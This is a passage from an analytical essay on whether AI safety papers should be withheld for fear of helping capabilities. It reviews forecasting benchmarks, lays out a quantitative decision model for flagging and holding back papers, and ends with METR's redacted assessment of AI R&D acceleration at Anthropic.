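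Long delays affect how much credit some of the earlier forecasts deserve. Nanda's prediction that his grokking work would bring no direct capability benefit has held up for over three years. But if the work began with a 20% chance of eventually having a capability effect, and the median delay was four years, three years without one would only lower the chance of a later effect to 13%. Logical induction has a better record, having gone ten years without a clear capability use, but a long median delay is also most likely for that kind of theory.

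In practice nobody knows the median lag. Suppose it is equally likely to be two years or twenty. After five years with no effect, the chance that one is still to come is 11.3%, close to the figure for a known median of four years. After twenty years it is still 5.9%, compared with 0.8% for a known median of four. The chance falls quickly at first and then very slowly, because years with no effect gradually rule out the short lag but not the long one. Ke's results suggest that real research has a long tail like this.

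The assumption of a constant yearly chance is also wrong because a result may have no use until somebody invents something else. Kostoff describes a follow-up to TRACES that examined ten innovations, all of which needed further supporting inventions before they became acceptable products. RLHF for language depended on better language models, so its chance of mattering commercially was surely much higher in 2022 than in 2018. If a result goes unused before the missing piece arrives, that is only weak evidence about what will happen afterwards. A team could make its forecast more useful by naming the missing piece and revisiting the forecast when someone builds it.

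Outsiders never see some side effects. If companies keep half of them secret, 58 of the 116 effects in the example will be public after five years, and the other 942 papers will appear to have had none. Of those 942, 58 will already have had a side effect in secret and 84 will have one later. The chance that a paper with no public side effect has had one or will have one is then 15%, instead of the 9.5% it would be without secrecy.

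### If AI speeds up the search

AI systems that do research could shorten these lags, because they can read old papers and try out ideas with little human effort. In an early example, Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had sped up a key calculation in training the company's Gemini models by 23%, which cut their total training time by 1%. The company said such work used to take weeks of expert effort and now took days of automated experiments. This is a saving in engineering time, which is only the last part of the lag, and it doesn't show that anyone now finds uses for published papers sooner.

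If the whole lag did shrink, old papers would be affected as well as new ones. Of the 884 papers that had shown no effect after five years, 84 would eventually have one. If the median wait for those effects suddenly dropped from four years to one, about 63 of them would appear within two years, compared with 25 at the old pace. A team that had decided to publish because it expected the field to move slowly would see its forecast fail years later. But the absence of an effect would also become stronger evidence that none was coming. After three more years without one, the chance of a later effect would be 1.3%, compared with 5.9% at the old pace.

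## Tests of whether experts and AI models can predict research outcomes

A team can't wait ten years to see its paper's effects before deciding whether to publish, so it has to rely on somebody's judgment. Nobody seems to have published a test of how well people or AI models predict capability side effects. In an ideal test, researchers would draw several hundred safety papers at random before publication and ask the authors and some outsiders how likely each paper was to have a specific effect within a specific period. Judges who hadn't seen the forecasts would check the outcomes later.

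The test would be slow to run. If 2% of safety papers have a notable side effect, as in the invented example earlier, a sample of 500 would include only about ten such papers, and some of their side effects would take years to appear. Choosing the sample would also be hard. Ren and colleagues point out that people often count work as safety research simply because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it.

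Researchers have tested easier kinds of prediction, such as which of two ideas will work better, how much a change will improve a model, and which papers will attract citations or patents.

### Which of two ideas will work better

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers, such as two ways of tricking a model into breaking its rules. The forecaster had to predict which idea did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. People checked all 1,585 pairs in the test set by hand. Each pair included at least one idea published after June 2024, when the training data of the main model, GPT-4.1, ended.

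To see how well people could do this, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, and gave them 45 of the pairs. All five experts on a topic judged each of its pairs, taking about nine minutes per judgment, and the majority vote counted as their answer. They were right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as chance. Using only the most accurate expert on each topic, chosen with the answers already known, raised this to 60%. The team's system, a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 6,000 earlier pairs and given a tool for finding related papers, scored 64.4%.

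The system got seven more pairs right than the experts did, but with only 45 pairs, each score could easily be off by 15 percentage points. The pairs were also hard, since the same system got 77% on the full test set, and the experts might have done better on ordinary pairs. But their votes show little sign of shared knowledge. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if five people voted by tossing coins.

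Language models without the extra training did no better than a coin flip, even with the same search tool. GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, and the reasoning models o1 and o3 scored about the same or slightly better. However, an answer counted as wrong if it changed when the two ideas swapped places. Guessing at random each time would have scored 25% under this rule, so these models may have predicted outcomes a little better than the comparison with a coin flip suggests.

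About a year later, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) showed in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* that a much smaller model could learn the task. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which record how different methods score on the same benchmark, and kept 869 for testing. A model with 8 billion parameters got 30% or less right before training on the task and 77.1% after. A version of the smaller model that also explained its choice got 71.4%, and GPT-5, which had no special training, got 61.1%.

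Mule and colleagues' main test is less of a forecast than Wen's, because the training and test ideas come from the same years. A model could learn which kinds of method worked best in 2021, for example, and apply that to other ideas from 2021. However, they found that the skill carried over to newer papers from other fields and to pairs that Wen's team had collected.

Both results depend on having thousands of past outcomes to learn from. Nobody has documented thousands of capability side effects, so a model can't be trained this way to predict them. The forecasting task is also much better defined than the safety team's. The forecaster knows both ideas and the benchmark, and one idea must do better than the other, whereas a safety team doesn't know who will use its method or what they will try it on.

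### How large an effect will be

Newer models do fairly well at a narrower task. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose 288 changes to working programs for eight small machine learning tasks, such as estimating taxi fares or identifying dog breeds. Half were meant to improve the program's score and half to worsen it while still looking reasonable. Five models then predicted the new score from the program, its original score and the proposed change.

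The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes. Its predictions accounted for 49% of the variation in the size of the effect. GPT-6 Astra scored 76% and 38% on these measures, and the weakest model, Kimi K3, scored 69% and 13%. These models had no special training for the task, so the chance-level results from 2025 no longer indicate how well unaided models can predict results from a detailed description of an experiment.

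They still made bad mistakes. GPT-6 Astra proposed constraining the dog breed classifier ten times as strongly and expected the classifier to get worse. Opus 5.5 also predicted a large drop, but the score rose a lot.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When the real change was 2 units (a unit being the typical spread of outcomes on a task), Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. But a sensible forecaster should look like this. If you can't tell which of several promising ideas will be the big success, you should predict a moderate gain for each, and your prediction for the winner will turn out too low. The calculation can also go the other way, starting from the predictions. If the slope of predicted against actual change is $b$, the slope of actual against predicted change is

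$$\frac{R^2}{b} = \frac{0.49}{0.61} \approx 0.8$$

When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1 unit, the actual change averaged about 0.8, so by that measure its predictions were slightly too large.

Likewise, someone who looks only at capability side effects that turned out to be large can find that most forecasts were too low, even if the forecasters were perfectly calibrated. This selection effect is separate from hindsight bias, and written records of the forecasts don't remove it.

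*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models and 24 human experts design experiments in AI research, then had models predict the scores of 1,173 of those experiments. It divided each error by the typical change in score between consecutive experiments in the same series, so a prediction that was off by 1 point when scores usually moved by 2 had an error of 0.5. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.608. Rerunning some experiments with different random settings suggested that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, because part of each outcome is impossible to predict. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors, and if the trend continues they will have closed 90% of it by October 2030.

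No similar floor exists for side effects, because nobody can rerun history to find out how much of a paper's later influence was luck. The experiments in *TasteVal* also mostly recombined known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model compare 540 of the AI systems' final submissions with the literature, and it found no entirely new component in any of them. The human experts' submissions had none either. Predicting the results of recombining known methods is easier than predicting what people will do with a new idea.

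Experts may know when they can't predict an outcome. *SciPredict* (2026) covers 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. AI models got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts about 20%. But the experts' accuracy was about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable without doing the experiment, and about 80% on those they considered most predictable. If this holds for side effects, a team's statement that it can't predict how others will use a paper would be informative. All these experiments had a definite result, though, and it may be hard to judge whether a side effect is predictable.

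### Authors ranking their own papers

Authors know far more about a paper than an expert who spends nine minutes on a summary. An experiment at the ICML conference offers evidence on whether this knowledge helps. In January 2023, just after the submission deadline, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, asked all authors with more than one submission to rank their own papers by quality. The organisers told authors that the rankings would not affect which papers were accepted, so authors had little reason to exaggerate. In total, 1,342 authors ranked 2,592 submissions.

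In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) later counted citations from July 2023 to November 2024. They could match 1,527 of the papers, by 797 authors. Papers that an author had ranked first received 20 citations on average, twice as many as those ranked last.

| | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|
| Average citations, accepted papers | 27.4 | 13.8 |
| Average citations, rejected papers | 12.4 | 6.4 |

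Reviewers' scores predicted citations less well than authors' own rankings did. Among accepted papers, those that reviewers scored highest out of an author's submissions averaged 25.6 citations and those they scored lowest averaged 17.6, a difference that could be due to chance. The most-cited paper, with 979 citations, had lower review scores than its authors' other submissions, but its authors had ranked it first.

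The authors also did fairly well at identifying the rare successes. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were ranked first by at least one author. This is less impressive than it sounds, because each of the 797 authors had a favourite, so up to about half of the 1,527 papers could have been ranked first by someone. Five of the 22 were ranked last by at least one author. Papers ranked first were roughly three times as likely as those ranked last to get more than 100 citations, but only 4.2% of them did.

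Authors may have partly caused the result by giving more talks about the papers they liked best. Su and colleagues found that the gap remained after controlling for self-citation and how early a paper appeared online, but neither measures how much authors promoted their papers overall.

Authors were slightly too confident that reviewers would agree with how they ranked their own papers. In the original survey, they gave an average chance of 36.6% that their lowest-ranked paper would score at least as well as their highest-ranked, and it did for 42.2% of them. The small gap suggests that authors have a reasonable sense of how noisy reviewing is, but it is little evidence of how well they would judge the chance of a rare event years away.

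Predicting citations is considerably different from predicting side effects. A ranking only compares an author's papers with each other, so a team with one paper can't use it to judge whether the risk is 1% or 30%. Citations reflect attention of any kind, including from other safety researchers. The 16-month window was also shorter than the time some of the best-documented side effects took to appear. Finally, a team that wants to publish has a motive to think its paper is harmless, which the ICML authors didn't have.

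### Attention, prizes and patents

Other tests use outcomes that a paper's authors don't control. *FAME* (Ding, Zhong et al., 2026) used 3,200 papers from three fast-moving areas of AI: time-series forecasting, attention mechanisms that need less computation, and image generation. It combined each paper's citations, media coverage and stars on GitHub (where programmers share code) into one impact score. Models then had to rank papers published between mid-2024 and late 2025 by this score.

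Leading language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did poorly, although they had 30 earlier papers with known impact scores as examples. Their rankings generally had a correlation below 0.25 with actual impact, and in some months it was close to zero. The researchers' own system averaged above 0.5. It places papers on a kind of map, where similar papers are close together, and tracks how the centre of each topic moves over time. A new paper gets the score

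$$S = \cos\big(z - \mu(t),\ \mu'(t)\big)$$

where $z$ is the paper's position, $\mu(t)$ is the centre of its topic when it came out, and $\mu'(t)$ is the direction in which the topic was moving. The score is close to 1 if the paper is ahead of its field in the direction the field is going, and close to −1 if it is behind.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models. They rated novelty, interest and potential impact, and the average of the three ratings was used as their forecast, so they were never directly asked to predict the score. Ding and colleagues also trained their system on impact figures collected at the end of the study, which a forecaster in 2024 couldn't have had.

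A more serious problem for predicting side effects is that the system compares a paper only with its own topic. The side effect of the induction heads paper lay in the direction that a different topic was moving. Someone could compute the same score against capability topics to see whether it picks out safety papers that later found a use there, but nobody seems to have tried. The score would still miss papers whose use appears many years later, a weakness that Ding and colleagues acknowledge.

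Some kinds of impact are easier to predict than others. *SCIIMPACT* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 215,928 pairs of papers, datasets and other research outputs from 19 fields. Models had to pick the output in each pair that had more impact of a given kind, and guessing would score 50%. The table compares OpenAI's o4-mini with a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the task.

| Kind of impact | o4-mini | Small trained model |
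|---|---|---|
| Awards | 77.2% | 83.7% |
| Citations | 68.8% | 69.9% |
| GitHub stars | 65.8% | 62.6% |
| News and social media | 62.7% | 72.0% |
| Patent references | 60.4% | 64.0% |
| Dataset downloads | 58.9% | 63.0% |
| Model downloads | 55.7% | 64.4% |

Awards were the easiest to predict. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because a small committee with fairly consistent tastes decides them, while patents also depend on things that aren't in the paper, such as market timing. Some of the accuracy may come from memory, since a model has probably read about Nobel Prize-winning work during training. The patent results are the closest to practical use, but they don't test whether a model can predict if a paper will be used at all, which is usually the question for a side effect. Both papers in each pair had at least five patent references, so the model had to predict which of two heavily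 used papers would be used more.

Tao, Thelwall and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?*, had three models rate 107,615 biotechnology papers from 1980 to 2015, including papers that no patent had cited. They compared the ratings with the number of patents that cited each paper. The ratings matched patent impact much more closely for groups of papers than for single papers. GPT-5-mini's average rating for a field had a correlation of 0.895 with the field's average patent impact. For individual papers, the correlation was 0.494 in pharmacology, one of the highest of any field, and 0.059 in business and management.

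The models scored each paper on five features, such as whether somebody could implement the result and whether parts of it were reusable. Separately, they directly estimated the paper's patent impact over ten years. The feature scores were high for 89% of the papers that turned out to have high impact, but also for many that didn't. The direct estimates were high for only 56% of the high-impact papers, but papers with high estimates were 10.6 times as likely as a random paper to have high impact. The feature scores resemble the x-risk sheet's questions about general capabilities, so a sheet like that may also catch most side effects but raise many false alarms.

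Even so, if only one paper in 100 has a high impact, about nine in ten of the papers that such a rating picks out will not have one. Tao and colleagues recommend using the ratings to narrow down a large collection of papers and advise against treating them as precise forecasts for single papers. They also warn that the models' training data may have included information about which papers became important. A model's rating of a famous 1990s discovery could then be affected by hindsight, like the judgments of Fischhoff's students who had been told the outcome.

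### Papers that surprise a language model

Forecasters may be least sure about the papers with the most unexpected uses. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (Zhang and Evans, 2025) measures how surprising a paper is by the perplexity of its abstract, which is higher when a language model predicts the text less well. The study covers more than two million papers published after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised them. Replacing words with synonyms changed the scores only slightly, which suggests that perplexity mostly reflects a paper's ideas, though unusual writing may still have some effect.

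Reviewers were less confident about papers with high perplexity, disagreed about them more, and used words like "perhaps" and "might" more often. In the natural and social sciences, high-perplexity papers were more common in both the most and the least prestigious journals. Conference papers that won awards also had higher perplexity than those that did not.

| Group of papers | Average perplexity |
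|---|---|
| Ordinary research articles | 9.15 |
| Articles in *Nature*'s list of ten people who shaped science in 2024 | 12.25 |
| Retracted articles | 12.09 |

Retracted articles were therefore about as surprising as some of the year's most celebrated work. A high score is a sign that a paper could turn out very well or very badly, but it can't be used to predict which. "Transformative" is also a strong word for the evidence so far. Most of the papers date from 2023 or later, so Zhang and Evans had to rely on early signs such as awards and journal prestige. Some of the relationships are also very weak.

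Two of their findings are still relevant to side effects. Surprising papers were cited across more disciplines, and surprising papers in top journals got fewer citations at first. If safety papers follow the same pattern, those most likely to be used in another field will look unimportant for the first year or two, and experts consulted beforehand will disagree about them. A safety team that gets different answers from three colleagues therefore shouldn't be reassured by the average.

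### How authors can be right when experts are near chance

Two differences help explain why authors could tell which of their papers would get twice the citations, while five experts together couldn't tell which of two ideas would work. The authors had already run their experiments and seen the results. They also had a much easier target, because a ranking can be wrong about most individual papers and still produce a large difference in averages.

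A safety team has an author's advantage on only some questions. It knows how well its method worked, how much effort the result took, and whether its training code is unusually fast. It is probably also a good judge of whether a paper is its most important of the year. But what others do with the result depends on people the team may never have met and on problems those people haven't told anyone about. For example, Anthropic could know that the evidence in its induction heads paper was strong without knowing that a group at Stanford would need a test for new architectures.

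The trained systems have a similar limit. They do well on questions that resemble thousands of earlier ones, such as which of two methods will score higher on a benchmark, but major side effects are rare and don't resemble each other much. RLHF and induction heads, for example, affected capabilities in such different ways that training a system on the first case would have done little to help it predict the second.

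The tests also did not measure counterfactual effects, so even a forecaster who correctly predicted every citation and patent would not know whether publishing the paper made a difference.

### Models that nobody has tested on this

AI models have improved quickly at predicting experiments, but the tests discussed here don't show whether the newest models can also predict what happens to a paper, because most of the tests used older ones. GPT-5 was the newest model in the tests on pairs of ideas, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the newest in *FAME*, and the biotechnology study used GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Flash. Bansal's team tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, but only on experiments that finish within 15 minutes. None of the studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

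Testing AI models' forecasts of long-term impact will be difficult. To be sure that a model is forecasting rather than remembering, researchers have to use papers published after its training data ends. For a model released in late 2026, those papers are at most a few months or perhaps a year or two old, and most of their side effects won't have happened yet. By the time the outcomes are known, the model will be obsolete. Zhu and colleagues mention that researchers could instead train a model only on text from before a certain date. They could then give the first RLHF paper to a capable model whose training data ended in early 2017, and compare its forecast with what happened. Making such a model capable enough would be difficult, since modern models learn from a great deal of text that didn't exist in 2017.

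## How accurate a forecast must be to guide a decision about one paper

Nobody has measured how well people or AI models predict capability side effects, but we can work out how accurate their forecasts would need to be. A safety team with a finished paper can publish it or hold it back, and a forecast helps only if it is accurate enough to change that choice.

### Weighing the harm against the loss

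Holding a paper back has a definite cost, because other safety researchers can't use the result, check it or build on it. Call this lost safety value $S$. The benefit is less certain. Suppose somebody has flagged the paper as risky. Let $p$ be the chance that a flagged paper would have a notable side effect, $H$ the harm that effect would do, and $c$ the share of the harm that holding the paper back would prevent. The team should hold it back if

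$$p \times c \times H > S$$

$S$ is the value of publishing the result, which can be much smaller than the value of having it. A large company can apply an unpublished safety method to its own models, but a small group that trains no large models achieves almost nothing until somebody else reads its paper.

The rule includes $c$ because other people may find the result anyway. Suppose a training trick would be used for five years before something better replaced it. If another group would have found it within six months, the delay that *Project Proposal* considers likely, holding the paper back prevents only about a tenth of the harm. Secrecy also depends on everyone else who has the result. If five groups have it and each independently has an 80% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all five do is only about a third. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann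 and colleagues, raises a similar problem about advanced AI. Even if 90% of groups are very careful, the others may be the ones that build it.

Rediscovery can also restore the safety value. If another group publishes the whole paper six months later, safety researchers lose only six months' use of it. $S$ shrinks along with the preventable harm, and the decision hardly changes. The discount matters most when others would rediscover only the part that helps capabilities. An engineer who wants cheaper training may well reinvent the data-cleaning method in the truthfulness team's appendix, but has no reason to reinvent the work on truthfulness. Withholding that paper would lose its safety value and delay the harm by only a few months.

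### One thousand papers and a fairly good judge

Under the invented base rate used earlier, 20 of 1,000 safety papers have a notable side effect. Suppose a judge flags 70% of those 20 and wrongly flags 20% of the other 980.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable side effect | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| No notable side effect | 196 | 784 | 980 |
| Total | 210 | 790 | 1,000 |

Only 14 of the 210 flags (6.7%) are right. If teams hold back every flagged paper, they hold back 15 papers for each harmful one they catch, and they still publish six harmful papers.

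A flag from the judge raises the chance of a side effect from 2% to 6.7%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 0.8%. But a flagged paper is still very probably harmless. If holding it back would prevent half the harm, doing so is justified only when the side effect is more than 30 times as bad as losing the paper's safety value.

The result depends heavily on the invented numbers:

| Base rate | Harmful papers flagged | Harmless papers flagged | Chance that a flag is right | Papers held per harmful one caught |
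|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 20% | 6.7% | 15 |
| 0.5% | 70% | 20% | 1.7% | 58 |
| 10% | 70% | 20% | 28% | 3.6 |
| 2% | 100% | 20% | 9.3% | 11 |
| 2% | 70% | 5% | 22% | 4.5 |
| 2% | 70% | 1% | 59% | 1.7 |

Catching every harmful paper helps surprisingly little. Cutting false alarms from 20% to 5% helps much more, because there are 49 harmless papers for every harmful one. The odds show why:

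$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\text{base rate}}{1 - \text{base rate}} \times \frac{\text{share of harmful papers flagged}}{\text{share of harmless papers flagged}}$$

With a 2% base rate, the odds start at 1 to 49. A flag from the judge multiplies those odds by 3.5, which is its 70% catch rate divided by its 20% false-alarm rate. A perfect catch rate would raise the multiplier only to 5.

The same calculation, run in reverse, gives the accuracy a team would need. The table shows the highest false-alarm rate at which holding back flagged papers still makes sense, assuming throughout that the judge catches 70% of harmful papers. Harm is measured in units of one paper's safety value.

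| Harm from a side effect | If holding back prevents half | If it prevents a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 0.7% | No judge is good enough |
| 10 units | 5.7% | No judge is good enough |
| 30 units | 20% | 2.9% |
| 100 units | 70% | 13% |

In two of these cases, even a certain forecast wouldn't justify holding the paper back, because the preventable harm is no larger than the safety value lost. At the other extreme, with harm of 100 units and half of it preventable, a team that held papers back at random would do no worse than one that published them all. Accuracy matters most between these extremes, where a team would need a judge whose flags multiply the odds that a paper is harmful by roughly five to 25. For comparison, the biotechnology papers that AI models rated highly were 10.6 times as likely as a random paper to have high patent impact, but nobody knows whether any forecaster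 could do as well on side effects.

A team can also reduce false alarms by asking a second judge about the flagged papers. If the second judge is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, both judges will flag about 49 papers, of which ten (20%) will be harmful. But the team will miss ten harmful papers instead of six. Real judges' mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. Two interpretability researchers who have never designed a language model, for example, will probably overlook the same uses.

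Wasil and colleagues suggest that AI companies set up a board with members from the safety, governance and security teams to skim each paper and choose a few for full review. They expected three to ten full reviews a year at a large company, which seems manageable. If a flag leads only to a two-week review, a false alarm delays the paper by two weeks and adds some reading, so a fairly inaccurate judge can be good enough to decide which papers to flag.

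### When one paper does most of the harm

We have assumed so far that every side effect does the same amount of harm. This is unrealistic, because RLHF probably had a larger effect than most of the other cases combined. Suppose instead that 19 of the 20 harmful papers each do 10 units of harm and the other does 1,000, and that holding a paper back prevents half of its harm.

Without the big paper, holding back a flagged paper would prevent a third of a unit of harm on average and lose one unit of safety value, so teams should publish. With the big paper included, the average harm from the 20 papers rises to 59.5 units, and holding back a flagged paper prevents about two units. Teams should then hold back all 210 flagged papers, because any of them might be the big one.

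That policy gains about 207 units on average. Teams gain about 356 units if the judge flags the big paper and lose about 143 if it doesn't, because they have held back nearly 200 harmless papers to prevent some minor side effects. The policy breaks even if the judge has a 29% chance of flagging the big paper. If that chance is only 20%, the same as for a harmless paper, the policy loses 43 units on average.

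A judge's overall record is weak evidence of whether they would catch the one paper that matters most. Missing it might lower their catch rate only from 14 out of 20 to 13 out of 20, a drop that is easy to overlook. Judges may also do worse on the most important papers, because papers with very unexpected uses don't resemble past cases. In 2023, the AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan similarly expected a small number of publication decisions to account for most of the impact, so a team that has published five minor results without trouble shouldn't conclude that a major one will be fine too.

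They also thought that interpretability results would probably help capabilities roughly in proportion to how much they help safety. If the big paper also has 1,000 units of safety value, holding back flagged papers loses about 909 units of safety value on average and prevents about 417 units of harm. Teams should then publish, which reverses the earlier conclusion about rare large harms. A team worried that its paper might be the next RLHF should therefore ask how much safety researchers would lose without it, rather than assume the loss would be the same as for an ordinary paper.

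### Showing risky work to a few people first

Hobbhahn and Chan proposed that authors publish interpretability work widely if it has little capability potential, and otherwise show it first to a few trusted people and organisations. This is appealing because less safety value is lost if a false alarm delays a paper. If the trusted readers can supply half of the paper's safety value and nobody leaks the paper, the harm needed to justify the delay falls from 30 units to 15. The readers may also notice a use that the authors missed.

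Wasil and colleagues describe a successful case of selective disclosure in biology. In 2012, scientists discovered a new form of a highly lethal nerve toxin. They left its genetic sequence out of their first publication but shared it with other researchers to help them develop an antitoxin quickly. The danger was obvious, and the scientists knew who needed the sequence and why.

RLHF would have been much harder to contain. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind did the 2017 work, and any list of trusted organisations at the time would surely have included both. Restricting the paper to trusted readers might have slowed OpenAI's competitors, but OpenAI would still have had the method it later used to train ChatGPT.

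Soares's preferred version would deal with this problem. He wanted a large interpretability community whose members shared results freely with each other but with no one else, and promised not to use them to advance capabilities until people understood intelligence well enough to do so wisely. He admitted that this would take an unrealistic degree of coordination. Another supporter of restricted sharing, when asked how it would work outside a single organisation, had no good answer beyond a rough idea for a website where authors choose their readers and a legal agreement against using the work for capabilities.

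Restricted sharing may also lose more safety value than it appears to. One participant in the 2023 debate argued that interpretability needs good software as well as insights, and that software gets better when thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it. This person would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years' time if it meant that developers could easily look inside their models and routinely did so. On this view, sharing with 20 trusted readers provides far less than half of the safety value.

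### Ignoring indirect uses

Nanda advised researchers to ask whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher, and to stop worrying about vaguer effects, such as attracting people to the field or providing a basic insight that somebody later builds on. He thought these effects were too hard to track and that trying to track them would paralyse researchers. He especially wanted newcomers to worry less, because an unsupervised first project is unlikely to produce good research, let alone an accidental breakthrough in capabilities.

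The numbers give his view considerable support. Almost any result could inspire somebody, so a judge who counts indirect uses will flag almost everything. Suppose that looking only for direct uses cuts false alarms from 20% to 5% but also cuts the share of harmful papers caught from 70% to 50%. The judge now flags 59 papers, ten of them harmful, so 17% of flags are correct instead of 6.7%. Another participant made a similar distinction about nuclear physics. They said a physicist with a specific reason to think a result would help build a bomb should consider not publishing it, but withholding physics in general because it might somehow lead to a bomb would achieve practically nothing.

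Deciding what counts as a direct effect is difficult. Nanda gave induction heads as an example of a direct one, but nobody could use the finding in a language model until another group had designed a new kind of layer around it. In March 2022 this effect would have looked rather indirect. In 2017, so would the effect of RLHF on chatbots, because it depended on language models that nobody had built yet. The people RLHF directly helped were training simulated robots and programs that played Atari games.

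If the most harmful paper causes harm indirectly, Nanda's rule will probably miss it, and in the example with one big paper, that determines whether the policy is worthwhile. He could fairly reply that nobody would have caught it anyway. A judge who counts indirect uses would have flagged the big paper along with hundreds of others, and teams that published those others without trouble would soon have stopped listening to the judge.

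### Presuming that results are hazardous

MIRI's policy of treating results as hazardous until shown harmless makes sense if no judge can tell which papers are dangerous, because a team then has to treat all its papers alike. In the example, holding back all 1,000 papers loses 1,000 units of safety value and prevents 595 units of harm, so publishing everything is better. But if the big paper did more than 1,810 units of harm instead of 1,000, holding everything back would be better. People who expect advanced AI to cause a catastrophe could easily believe in harms that large.

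Wasil and colleagues point out that a team can publish a withheld result later but can't take back a published one, which also favours waiting. Nate Soares argued for potentially very long delays, because it can take a long time to see where an insight leads and MIRI would be better placed to judge later.

Waiting helps only if the team learns something or circumstances change. In 2011 a US advisory board asked scientists to remove details from a paper on making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. Leading researchers paused such work for a year, and *Science* eventually published the paper. Officials used the pause to develop safety standards, a purpose that didn't depend on predicting what readers would do with the details.

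A team that holds back a machine learning paper learns less by waiting. Even five years without a side effect after publication is only modest evidence that a result is harmless. If the result stays secret, the absence of side effects is no evidence, because nobody outside the team could use it. Withholding a result until it is shown harmless can therefore mean withholding it forever. Logical induction is an awkward case for MIRI's presumption, because the only strong evidence that it was safe to publish comes from the ten years after MIRI published it.

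MIRI probably gave up less under the policy than most safety teams would. Soares thought outsiders weren't getting much benefit from MIRI's papers anyway, so it gave up little by not writing more. He did acknowledge that releasing work later leaves others less time to build on it and makes duplicated effort more likely. An interpretability team whose papers hundreds of researchers use would give up far more.

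A delay can also have a built-in end. Under what Wasil and colleagues call responsive release, a team writes up a risky result, stores it in a private, time-stamped repository with a note explaining why, and publishes it when another team publishes a similar one. If nobody does so within a set period, the team can publish anyway. The time stamp lets the team show it was first. Robert Hooke did something similar in the 1670s, when he published his law of springs as an anagram and revealed the solution later.

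Responsive release fits the decision rule well, because once another team has published the result, holding it back no longer prevents anything. If enough teams used such repositories, they could also collect data that nobody has now on how often others rediscover a held-back result and how long it takes, instead of guessing at six months. But the optional release at the end works badly, because the papers still in the repository when the period ends are the ones nobody else has found, and keeping those secret prevents the most harm. Someone also has to decide whether another team's paper is similar enough, and safety researchers may lose useful work in the meantime. Wasil and colleagues suggest an appeal process for such cases.

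### Choosing what to work on

Nanda considered publication rules less important than the choice of research. He thought that if publishing a paper would do net harm, the researchers should probably have worked on something else. Stephen Casper, another interpretability researcher, agreed that people should often avoid work that is too risky to publish, because others may misuse or copy it.

Dropping a project early loses less safety value because the team can do a different one instead. Suppose the next-best project is worth 80% as much to safety as the flagged one. Dropping the flagged project then loses only 0.2 units. With the original judge, that is worthwhile if a side effect would do more than six units of harm, compared with 30 for a finished paper. The judge will be less accurate before there are any results, but even one who catches only half of the harmful projects and wrongly flags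 30% of the rest would lower the threshold from 30 units to about 12.

This advantage depends on the researchers being able to switch. Somebody who has spent years on interpretability can't produce 80% as much value in another field next month. What researchers would otherwise work on might also be worse. One academic in the debate had colleagues who wrote many ordinary machine learning papers and would move to safety research only if they found it interesting or prestigious. They would be drawn to topics that also help capabilities, but that could still be better than their previous work.

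The larger difficulty is that avoiding a research direction prevents harm only if the direction would have caused it. For example, a researcher who heeded Critch and Krueger's 2020 warning about inferring what people believe would have given up the work's safety value without preventing the feared effect, which came about another way. RLHF is a better case for deciding early whether to pursue a direction, since Christiano came to think that waiting for others to develop it had been a serious alternative. But in 2017 he expected work on harder safety problems to start much sooner than it did, so he would have overestimated how much safety researchers would lose by waiting.

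### Evidence that Anthropic withheld in November 2026

AI companies already make decisions like these about evidence that bears on safety. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and their risks, examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had access to internal data, and Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing it as confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

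METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the findings depended on the removed material. It freely published its highest-level conclusions about risk and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but they can't check how well the evidence supports the conclusions. This matters because METR acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

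The stakes are fairly high. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders who disagree with either judgment would want to see the evidence.

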